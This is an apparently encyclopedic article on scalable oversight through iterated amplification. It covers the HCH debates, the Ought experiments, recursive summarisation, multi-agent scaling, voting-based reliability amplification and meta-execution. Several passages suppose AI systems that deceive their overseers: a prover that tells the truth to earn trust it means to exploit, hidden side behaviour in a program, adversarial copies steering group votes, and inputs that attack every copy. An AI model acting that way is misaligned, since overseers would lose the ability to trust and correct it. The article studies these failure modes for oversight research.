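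One trivial solution is for the workers to run, by hand, a program for an AI system that invents the method. This is possible because people who follow simple written rules can together carry out any computation. Yudkowsky excluded this solution because the workers would have no influence over what the program did. He compared them to the person in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows only English produces fluent Chinese replies by following rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that, similarly, kind and honest people who operate the parts of a machine do not make the machine kind or honest. Even if they were free to break the rules, they couldn't tell whether a calculation served a good purpose or a bad one.

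A day is too short for one worker to understand the method. But if no worker has to understand it, the workers' good judgement, which was the reason for building the system out of people, no longer controls the result.

Christiano agreed that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He thought harmful behaviour comes specifically from a process that searches hard for whatever scores well by some measure. He hoped to start with workers who do no such harmful searching and to combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it. He conceded that workers with good intentions could still carry out such a search together, and that amplification would then have achieved nothing. On ability, he expected that people, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter. He saw his dispute with Yudkowsky as being about how far thinking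 can be decomposed, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results.

Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Paul Christiano could do good things. But he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel.

Christiano's proposed experiments could settle what a group of novices can do more easily than whether the group would stay in control. If the novices invented an optimisation method, Yudkowsky would be wrong about their ability, but the result would not show that they would have noticed if the method had served somebody else's purpose.

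### Ramanujan, and checking without producing

The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight he could not explain. Others have since proved almost all of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu retells a story about a puzzle Ramanujan solved. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The puzzle is to find n and a house x such that the house numbers on each side of x have the same total. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, an expression built from fractions within fractions, that gave the answer for every such street. He said he had known at once that the answer would be a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

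A little algebra turns the condition into x² = n(n + 1)/2. The answer is n = 288 and x = 204, and anyone who can add can check that the numbers on each side total 20,706. A group could also find this answer without insight if each of 451 people tested one value of n. But they would find only this street, while Ramanujan's formula gives every street that satisfies the condition, including those with 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses.

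Zhu's objection concerns an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Epistemic dominance, a demanding standard of oversight, would require HCH to know everything the prover knows. Zhu agreed that people can verify Ramanujan's results by breaking the reasoning into explicit steps. But he saw no reason to think such steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results, since no later mathematician has managed to reason as Ramanujan did.

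Many kinds of feedback require only the ability to check an answer. A teacher can mark a proof that she could not have found, and a proof checker can reward a prover correctly without information about how it found its proofs. Christiano suspected that the gap between evaluating and producing arguments was only superficial, because people who can evaluate arguments can search for good ones together. Such a search works for the street puzzle, which has 451 possibilities. It is much less practical for a general formula, because the group would have to search an enormous space without Ramanujan's sense of where to look.

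Checking the output is not enough when something important about it is hard to see. Yudkowsky gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes. It is easy to test whether the program solves them, but much harder to make sure that it doesn't also manipulate the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. An overseer who has to catch such hidden behavior may need the knowledge available to the system that wrote the program, so Zhu's objection applies again.

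Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the prover, working out how and why it succeeded and then reasoning in the same way. He doubted that the overseer would have enough computation to do this. Christiano wanted the overseer's computation to grow only in proportion to the computation it oversees, but untangling an opaque method may require new theory. Suppose the number of steps needed to understand a computation grows with the square of its length. Understanding a computation of a thousand steps then takes a million steps, and understanding one of a million steps takes a trillion. A commenter suggested a less demanding policy, in which the overseer rejects any computation it can't understand within its limit. That would be safer, but the overseer would also reject good work whose methods it couldn't untangle, such as Ramanujan's.

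According to a later reply to Wei Dai, an overseer may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If the prover's theorems have always turned out true, the overseer can infer that the prover generally produces true statements, including some that nobody can check. This inference is reasonable unless the prover has told the truth to earn trust that it means to exploit. In that case, the overseer would need to know about the prover's plan, which does not appear in its theorems.

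### Ten minutes on someone else's program

Ought, a research organisation, began testing the factored cognition hypothesis with people in 2018. In its relay experiment, programmers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming. Each had ten minutes before the next person took over the notes and code. One programmer working alone would have needed about 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

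The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, so many problems received about as much work as one person would have needed. In one case, 41 people worked on a problem without solving it, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code that nobody could find in ten minutes. Another attempt produced an answer that was off by one part in a hundred million.

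One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the full ten minutes reading. Progress was easiest when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that required no understanding of the wider problem. On one of the puzzles they solved, players built quickly on each other's work.

The players were inexperienced, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. They also worked in a chain, whereas HCH is a tree in which separate people answer separate questions. The experiment showed how much effort it takes to hand over an unfinished problem, but it was a weaker test of whether practised people could divide a problem well.

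### Judging an argument one step at a time

In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Judges who had not read the review each rated how likely one step was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough.

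The analysis covered 49 of these arguments, and the experiment collected 2,722 judgements. Judges who saw only the main claim did about as well as chance, at 55% accuracy. Accuracy was 65% when the quotations supported the main claim directly and 69% when a layer of smaller claims came in between. With this extra layer, the group accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but also only 10 of the 24 true ones.

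The researchers chose the rules for combining ratings after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument, so these figures are probably too high. Three other rules gave accuracies between 55% and 67% for the longest arguments. The experiment was also too small to show that the extra layer helped.

Under one of those rules, the group accepted nine false claims. In eight of these cases, judges didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Some individual steps were also still too complex in eight of the nine. For example, one claim said that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but no short quotation was enough to show this. The group also rejected some true claims because the evidence was spread over whole paragraphs. A reviewer may convey admiration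 for a film through many small remarks, none of which proves much alone.

### Whether bureaucracies are a fair comparison

In 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth published a deliberately one-sided attack on these ideas. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and argued that ordinary companies had already tested it. He wrote that most people in a bureaucracy mean well, but bureaucracies are still incompetent because few people can coordinate work or connect its parts. He gave the example of a business owner who works with a lawyer on a contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected an owner with legal training to write a better contract than the two of them together.

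A commenter with experience of engineering teams gave a similar account. Ten engineers can design something better than any one of them could, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the design. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would fail. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, while a hundred form 4,950. Software agents have the same difficulty. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that efficiency does not scale linearly with the number of agents, and that planning how agents communicate can limit coordination overhead.

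Wentworth also worried that people would pass persuasive messages up the tree whether or not they were true. Someone far down might ignore their question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing such a message, a tree of 88,573 people, the size reached after ten rounds with three subquestions each, would produce about 89 of them. The most persuasive would be the most likely to reach the top.

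Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that HCH would differ from a bureaucracy in ways that should help. Identical copies would have less reason to play office politics. Developers could also work out an elaborate method of cooperation and give it to every copy, while a company has to train each employee. And after a hundred rounds, with two subquestions per question, the system would approximate an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ members, which could use strategies that no company could. Wentworth accepted that shared training was an advantage and wanted researchers to test it on people. He doubted that the size would help, because bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow.

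Wei Dai supported Shah's first point by noting that most economic theories trace the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests. Wentworth thought that even without such conflicts, it would be hard to work out who had contributed what. A commenter gave the example of housemates who spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating rules about infection risk, although they already trusted each other to be honest. They shared goals but had not known how much each activity mattered to the others, and they saved most of this effort by putting a price on risk. Wei Dai replied that such extra work may not matter much for HCH, which has unlimited free labour.

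The participants also disagreed about the relay experiment. Wentworth saw it as confirming what companies already show. But Shah had also expected the failure. Before anyone played, he predicted that a particular hard problem would take more than 250 hours of work by 1,500 people, if they solved it at all. He was more hopeful about people with 30 minutes each. If supporters and critics both expected the result, it is weak evidence for either side.

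The critics granted that markets and production lines divide work very well. But they objected that amplification needs nearly every part of a problem to be divisible, so one part that can't be divided can ruin the result. On that view, whether the important tasks can be split matters more than whether some tasks can.

### Summaries of books that the judges had not read

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea on book summarisation, which divides naturally into smaller tasks. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. A version of GPT-3, an early large language model, summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. To train the model, people wrote summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level. They saw only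 the text the model had seen, so they could give feedback on a summary of many chapters without reading the chapters. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than fifty times as much if people had read whole books.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Summaries written by people were still much better on average. The model's full summaries received lower ratings than its work on any of the smaller tasks, because they contained the mistakes from every level below.

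Some of these mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a proposal of marriage. Even a good summary of a passage can omit what matters to the book. A detective story can depend on a detail that seemed trivial when it appeared. A growing resentment may show only in remarks too minor for any chapter summary, so the summary of the whole book leaves it out.

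The experiment thus showed that people can give useful feedback on summaries of a book they have not read, but not that their feedback was as good as a reader's. People at the upper levels judged each summary against the summaries below it, so they could not see what those had already lost. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the book might have helped, but their models could take in too little text at a time.

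### Models that consult themselves

Stronger models have since made the experiment easier to run. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system much like Christiano's most general design. A long text stays in the computer's memory, and the main model sees only basic facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes programs that search the text, cut it up and send pieces to other models. At greater depths, those models can do the same. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5, and its helpers were copies of the smaller GPT-5-mini. The scores, out of 100, were as follows:

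| Test | GPT-5 alone | Programs, no helpers | One level of helpers | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA (questions about large programs) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research across 1,000 documents) | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG (uses almost every line of a text) | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (uses almost every pair of entries) | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

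The last test has only 20 questions, but the rise from 0.1 to 76.0 is far too large to be luck. Much of the improvement in the table came from the programs alone. On the first two tests, many of the texts were too long for GPT-5 to read, so any method of reading them in parts would have helped. Deeper levels made a clear difference only on OOLONG-Pairs. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion led them to make redundant calls, break the required output format and run up enormous costs.

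In OOLONG-Pairs, each helper has an easy job, such as deciding what type of question an entry contains, and a program can combine the results. GPT-5 can handle each idea in the task, but it fails alone because there are too many pairs to keep track of. The result supports Christiano's belief that division can overcome a lack of time or memory. It does not bear much on Yudkowsky's workers, who would have to produce an idea that none of them could grasp.

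The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is a more impressive example of dividing up a problem. It has 43 million lines, far more than any of Axiom's agents could have read at once. An agent could rely on another's result by reading its exact statement, without following the proof, and Lean's kernel ensured that the parts fitted together. But mathematicians had already published a proof, so the agents did not have to discover most of the ideas or decide how to divide the problem.

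### Which tasks divide well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team in 260 configurations. Each team had the same computing budget as the single agent. On financial analysis, where agents can look into different parts of a question separately, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Teams tended to do worse wherever a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. By the paper's measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

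The planning result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that every problem can be divided, but the equal budgets make it a strict test, because team members have to spend part of their budget explaining things to each other. An amplified system may use thousands of times as much computation as the policy it starts from. The teams' losses show that dividing a plan is inefficient, but not whether a team with a far larger budget could succeed.

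For some tasks, researchers can measure how well the parts separate. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) does this with a quantity called treewidth. It treats a task as variables with constraints between them and arranges the variables in overlapping groups that form a tree. Treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, when the groups are chosen to make that size as small as possible. Suppose 100 towns along a road must each choose a radio frequency that differs from their neighbours'. Workers can take two adjacent towns each and need to agree only about the towns they share, so the treewidth is 1. If every town can interfere with every other, somebody has to consider all 100 together, and the treewidth is 99.

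Treewidth makes the disagreement between Christiano and his critics precise for problems of this form, because when it is low, workers who each see only a small part of the problem can solve the whole. But someone first has to list the variables and constraints. Nobody has such a list for the theme of a novel, and writing one for general relativity would require much of the understanding that the workers lack.

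### Putting the pieces together

Splitting a question into sensible sub-questions does not guarantee a correct answer. In a pilot study, *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini split 82 questions about databases into 258 sub-questions. Annotators judged 250 of these (96.9%) to be relevant and logically correct. The study concluded that bad sub-questions were probably not the main source of wrong answers. Even valid sub-questions can leave something out or come in the wrong order, and the model can make mistakes when it combines them into a single query.

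An overseer who reviews only the pieces of a task will tend to miss omissions, because every remaining piece looks fine. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, for example, the model's subtasks for the gardening conversation left out the question of deception. Ought's judges also had difficulty noticing missing evidence.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider this problem in assessments of whether an AI system is safe. Dividing such an assessment helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but someone must then combine the evidence, and the result can be as hard to judge as any of the parts. Suppose three experiments suggest a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they fail independently, all three will mislead only 0.1% of the time. If they rest on the same doubtful assumption, all three may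 mislead 10% of the time. In either case, the people who reviewed the separate experiments may have made no mistakes. Someone still has to work out how much the experiments have in common, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods of dividing up oversight have no good way to do this.

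## How random errors grow and how voting reduces them

Dividing a task among ten copies of a policy creates ten chances of a mistake. Suppose that each call fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that any failure spoils the combined answer. All ten calls succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the amplified policy fails in about 10% of cases. It can answer harder questions than the original policy, but it fails nearly ten times as often. (*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) contains a proof that, under these assumptions, n copies working on separate subtasks fail at most n times as often as one.)

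If distillation copies the amplified policy exactly, the next round starts with the higher failure rate. A very reliable starting policy only delays the problem. A policy that fails once in a million calls fails about once in 100,000 after one round and once in 10,000 after two. After six rounds, each answer depends on a million calls to the original policy, and the probability that at least one failed is about 63%.

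Existing systems often start from much worse rates. In *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, Rong He (2026) estimated from 1,012 records of AI agents working in teams that about one in sixteen briefs from one agent to another led to work that missed its target. At that rate, ten briefs would include at least one such failure 47% of the time. If each brief is for a different job, no job has a second attempt to compare with the first.

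### Three copies and a vote

In 2016, Christiano proposed offsetting this loss of reliability by pairing capability amplification with a second procedure, which he called reliability amplification. It combines copies of a policy into a new policy that is less likely to fail but usually somewhat less capable.

Christiano modelled an unreliable policy as a random draw that gives a benign policy, roughly one that never works against the people using it, with probability 1 − ε, and an adversarial policy that might do anything with probability ε. He called such a mixture ε-close to benign, because no event's probability differs by more than ε from what it would be under the benign policy. The aim is to combine many copies into a policy of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε.

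In Christiano's procedure, three independently drawn copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random. If each copy's chance ε of being adversarial is 1%, all three are benign 97% of the time. Two or three are adversarial with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03%, and Christiano counted those cases as lost.

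That leaves the 2.9% of cases with exactly one adversarial copy. Choosing among the three proposals at random would not help, because the bad proposal would win a third of the time and drawing three copies makes a bad proposal about three times as likely. Any improvement therefore depends on the benign copies recognising good proposals better than chance. If the bad proposal beats two good ones with probability q, the group fails with probability about 3qε + 3ε², which for small ε is an improvement whenever q is below one third. The failure rate falls from 1% to 0.03% at best, when q is zero, and only to about 0.3% when q is 10%.

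A commenter asked why a policy would turn bad at random rather than in response to particular inputs. The model assumes random failures because a benign policy, in Christiano's sense, has to be benign on every input. Voting does not protect against failures that all the copies share.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Early computers had a similar problem because their components often malfunctioned. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to control such errors. He showed that without any control, a memory unit with a 1% chance of flipping its contents in each cycle has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles, hardly better than a coin toss.

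His remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and pass their outputs through a component that reports the majority. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently, and the majority component itself malfunctions with probability v, the output is wrong with probability

v + (1 − 2v)(3η² − 2η³).

When v is less than one sixth, repeating this step brings the error rate to a stable level slightly above v. When v is larger, the error rate approaches one half, however accurate the inputs were. In a real circuit, many components combine different signals, which can't correct each other. Von Neumann's proof that his construction works for circuits in general requires components to fail less than 0.73% of the time.

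The construction was also very expensive. The number of components roughly triples with each layer of the circuit, so ten layers multiply it by about 59,000, and von Neumann called the method impractical. Christiano's scheme avoids this growth, because distillation replaces the whole group with one fast model after every round. (Training that model can introduce errors of its own.)

Von Neumann then designed a system that carries each signal on a bundle of lines, most of which should agree. Its "executive organs" do the computing and can double the share of wrong lines. Its "restoring organs" then take majorities within the bundle, which lowers that share again, such as from 20% to 10.4%. Capability amplification resembles the executive organs, and voting resembles the restoring organs. The design works only if errors fall on the lines at random, so von Neumann shuffled the lines before each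 vote to keep copies of one signal from voting together.

### Why people are harder to combine than circuits

The three circuits should all produce the same output, so a majority is easy to find, but good advisers may give different answers that are all acceptable. Christiano illustrates this problem with the earlier example of 99 acceptable answers and one bad one. If three copies of an adviser each choose at random from the 100 answers, they give three different answers 97% of the time, and counting identical answers can't identify a bad one. Unless the copies can recognise each other's answers as good, no procedure can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

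A sequence of decisions is harder still, because a good decision may depend on a plan that only one copy knows. Suppose three chess players vote on every move and agree to give up a knight to start one player's plan. If that player then fails, the other two are a knight down and don't know why. Christiano concluded that the copies would need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. It might be enough for each pair to share a plan, if the third copy could settle later disputes.

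The copies also need roughly equal abilities. If each copy has a 1% chance of being adversarial, a group of three has about a 3% chance of including an adversary. If that adversary is persuasive enough to win nearly every time, the group fails about three times as often as a single copy would. Even if its own proposals never win, a more capable adversary can steer the others towards whichever of their proposals has a flaw they haven't noticed.

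Finally, voting reduces capability even when it works perfectly, because discussion takes time. Unlike circuits, advisers have to examine each other's work, and an adviser who spends half the day criticising other people's proposals has only the other half to work on their own.

### Alternating amplification and voting

Whether voting can keep up with amplification depends on how often the policy fails to begin with. The following calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that copies fail independently, that two good copies always outvote a bad one, and that any failure among ten calls spoils the answer. In each round, voting first turns a failure rate of ε into 3ε² − 2ε³. Ten calls to the resulting policy then fail at a combined rate of

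1 − (1 − 3ε² + 2ε³)¹⁰.

For small ε, this is about 30ε², which is less than ε when ε is below one thirtieth. The exact threshold is about 3.5%. Errors shrink from round to round if the policy starts below it and grow if it starts above:

| Failure rate at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, no voting | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
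| 1%, with voting | 0.30% | 0.027% | 0.0002% | below 0.000001% |
| 5%, with voting | 7.0% | 13% | 39% | 98% |

The threshold depends on the number of calls per answer and the number of voters. If each answer needs a hundred calls, voting with three voters lowers the failure rate only for policies that fail less than about 0.33% of the time. With ten calls and five voters, the threshold rises to about 11%. He's estimate of one failed brief in sixteen, or 6.1%, lies between the ten-call thresholds for three and five voters. If those failures were independent, one round of ten calls would raise the failure rate to about 10% with three voters and lower it to about 2% with five.

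The timing of the vote also matters. With thirty calls, three voters can answer each of ten subquestions, or three groups can each answer the whole question and vote at the end. If single calls fail 1% of the time, voting on every subquestion leaves a failure rate of 0.3%. Voting only at the end leaves 2.6%, because each group has ten chances to go wrong before the vote. In Christiano's code for his scheme, the vote comes directly before the consultation.

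The illustration leaves out the human who combines the ten replies. Von Neumann noted that a machine with a single output line can't be more reliable than the component that produces the output, and a person who makes the final judgement limits an amplified system in the same way. If that person makes a random mistake on 0.5% of questions, the failure rate in the illustration settles at about 0.6% instead of falling towards zero. Christiano acknowledged that the reliability of the human, and of the training method, limits what his scheme can achieve. Von Neumann avoided his limit by spreading the output over many lines. The equivalent here is to have several people combine the replies independently and then vote, because a group can be more reliable than any of its members only if no single member makes the final judgement.

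### When the exchange is worth making

The illustration assumed the best case, in which two good copies always defeat a bad one. If the bad copy instead wins 10% of the time, a vote cuts a 1% failure rate to about 0.3%, and ten calls then raise it to about 3%. A second layer of voting, with nine copies instead of three, would bring the rate back almost exactly to 1%, and a third would reduce it further. But each layer also leaves the copies less time to think, and if voting reduces capability more than amplification increases it, the scheme produces no net gain in capability.

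Christiano expressed this trade-off as a condition. Suppose that one step of reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ. One step of capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. If developers take a steps of reliability amplification and c steps of capability amplification, the failure rate falls overall when

a log R > c log R′,

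and capability rises overall when

cΔ′ > aΔ.

To satisfy both, the ratio a/c must be greater than log R′/log R and less than Δ′/Δ. There is such a ratio exactly when

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability it costs to buy a unit back. (The logarithms are there because successive steps multiply failure rates but add to capability.)

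For example, suppose that amplification adds 3 points of capability and multiplies the failure rate by 10, while a vote lowers capability by 1 point and divides the failure rate by 3. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3 and the right side is about 2.1, so the condition holds. Two amplifications and five votes then add 1 point of capability overall and cut the failure rate by more than half. If each vote lowered capability by 2 points, the right side would be about 4.2, and no combination of the two steps could improve both capability and reliability.

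In the best case, voting reduces a failure rate of ε to about 3ε², dividing it by about 1/(3ε). That factor is 33 when ε is 1% and 3,333 when ε is 0.01%, so once failures are rare enough, the condition is met and a single vote can make up for the reliability lost in several amplifications. If voting only divides the failure rate by a fixed number, meeting the condition depends on how much reliability voting gains and amplification loses. Christiano considered it quite plausible that some procedure would meet the condition, but said it was "definitely not a sure thing".

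The condition also assumes that capability can be measured on a single scale and changes by the same amount at every step. Such a scale may not exist, since each of two policies may be better than the other at some tasks, and the gains may shrink in later rounds. Developers would therefore have to check the inequality again in each round.

### Rare mistakes in a reward

How much voting a scheme needs also depends on how developers train the next model. If an amplified system does something terrible 1% of the time, a model that imitates it perfectly will too.

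Christiano pointed out that reinforcement learning reduces the effect of rare mistakes of this kind. Suppose an overseer gives good actions a reward of 1 and terrible ones a reward of 0, but swaps the two 1% of the time. A terrible action then receives 0.01 on average and a good one 0.99, so a model that maximizes average reward will still choose the good action every time. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, mistakes made 1% of the time shift an action's average reward by at most 0.01, which can change which of two actions scores higher only if they were almost equally good.

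This protection is incomplete because training never finds the best behaviour exactly. The model will still sometimes choose badly, and amplification will multiply those failures like any others. Christiano therefore thought that voting might be necessary with reinforcement learning too. Averaging also works only if the overseer's mistakes are spread across many judgements, because an overseer who always rewards the same terrible action gives it an average reward of 1.

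### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) later tested voting on a very long chain of steps. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models working alone had almost always failed with more than about six disks.

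The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of the model. The copy received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the researchers collected replies until one had three more votes than any other, then accepted that reply.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. If one swaps right and wrong votes in any sequence that the right answer wins by k votes, the result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins by k votes. The two sequences differ only in that k factors of p have become factors of 1 − p. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore pᵏ to (1 − p)ᵏ, and the probability that it wins all s steps is

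[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

GPT-4.1-mini got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. Taking a single reply per move would therefore produce about a thousand errors over the whole puzzle, with practically no chance of a perfect solution. According to the formula, requiring a lead of two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. For a given chance of success, each vote added to the required lead allows nearly a thousand times as many moves, so the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

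The system solved the puzzle without error. A single copy of the model could not have done so, and the voting used no stronger model or checking program.

The task avoided nearly all the difficulties that Christiano had listed. Every move had exactly one right answer, so a program could count identical replies. No copy had a private plan, because all of them received the same strategy and the complete position. The voters were copies of one model with equal abilities, and each move was so easy that they had no need to discuss it. The researchers also supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the experiment tested how reliably the model could carry out a plan and not whether it could devise one. (A short computer program can solve the puzzle too, but the researchers chose it to measure reliability.)

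Voting after every move was essential. A model that is right 99% of the time on each move would get 1,000 moves in a row right only once in about 23,000 attempts, so voters who each produced 1,000 moves would almost never agree on a correct sequence. Fresh copies also start without the confusion that builds up in a long run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that one wrong step made the next about 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong when agents worked for 20 to 200 steps on software, computer-use and scientific tasks.

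Separate copies made nearly independent errors. In two test runs over the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two replies for a move were both wrong more often than chance would predict. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words and word fragments), since such replies often came from confused reasoning. One move still took 18 votes to settle, with some copies mistaking the bottom disk of a stack for the top one.

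*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the million-move experiment as an example of a general theory that dividing a task and cross-checking each part brings errors close to zero. The theory does not cover debates between models, whose messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. Christiano's procedure is closer to a debate than to a vote without discussion, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for it.

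### Longer chains and harder steps

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the model had to split up the task itself. For multiplication, copies of GPT-4.1-mini proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the proposals and later on the answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This version is closer to capability amplification, although multiplication still has exact answers and well-known ways to split it up.

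If a mistake leaves no visible trace in later steps, there is a limit to how cheap voting can be. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved that for some tasks of n steps, any method that only samples and votes within each step needs on the order of

(n/γ²) log(n/δ)

calls to keep the overall failure rate below δ. Here γ is the right answer's lead over the likeliest wrong one on a single call. A perfect check after each step removes the logarithm, because the system can simply retry until an answer passes. With a 1% error rate, that takes about 1.01 calls per step on average, plus the checks, whereas the million-move system needed at least three calls.

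They tested a related method on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of 16 calculations with numbers of up to sixteen digits. The model made an error in about 4.9% of steps. At that rate, 44.8% of chains should be entirely correct, and 51 out of 100 were. The researchers then added a check after every four steps and sent the model back to the last accepted result whenever a check failed. This raised the number of correct chains to 99 out of 100 and used the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain. To make the checks possible, a program merged each group of four steps into one formula, which few everyday tasks allow. Error rates also varied sharply from step to step, so a single average described the model's mistakes poorly.

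Such variation can make voting fail on tasks much shorter than the million-move puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, it takes only 168 moves. As before, every model received the correct strategy, and fresh copies handled each move. OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly always right on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few.

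Requiring a lead of three votes raised the success rate from 14% to 76% with 11 pieces a side, but only from 0% to 16% with 12. If a right answer gets 40% of the votes against a single rival, it wins by three votes only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers this to 2%. Pushkin and Abbé raised success to 100% with 11 pieces a side and 56% with 12 by having the model write out the next eight moves whenever the voters disagreed. This helped because a wrong move sometimes led to a contradiction that the model could detect.

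## Errors that voting cannot remove

If every copy of a policy gives the same wrong answer to 5% of the questions it might receive, voting cannot bring the failure rate below 5%, however many copies vote. A task that consists of ten questions drawn independently from the same pool, and that fails if any answer is wrong, would then fail with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If each copy instead erred independently with probability 5% on every question, a majority vote among nine copies on each question would cut the task's failure rate to about 0.03%.

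The 5% is also an average over some mix of questions, and the questions that reach the policy may be worse than average. Shared errors can arise or become more common because some inputs mislead every copy of the human, training can favour the mistakes that reviewers miss, and an argument can be so large that nobody finds its flaw.

### Inputs that mislead every copy

A commenter pointed out that Christiano's voting scheme makes errors more likely on questions where a policy is already very likely to fail. For example, if each copy independently fails on a question 80% of the time, a majority of three fails about 90% of the time.

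Christiano treated this as a separate problem. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagined that one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. A group of his copies could cope with that, because the others would almost certainly be fine. But a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work might persuade him every time, so it would also persuade every copy that saw it. He called such an input an attack. Threats, trickery or a badly designed interface could have the same effect. Security amplification is the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

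His proposed method, meta-execution, restricts what each copy sees. Suppose a policy fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, no copy reads a whole message. One copy receives only a reference to a list of characters and has others split the list into words. Each word goes to a different copy, which can answer questions about it. Other copies work out that the message describes somebody not doing a certain activity, but none of them sees the three words together. The copies also vary their own wording at random, so an attacker can't easily get one of them to write the phrase. No copy has to identify the phrase as dangerous, which matters if the attacker is smarter than the copies.

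Christiano gave a rough mathematical reason to expect this to work. He defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

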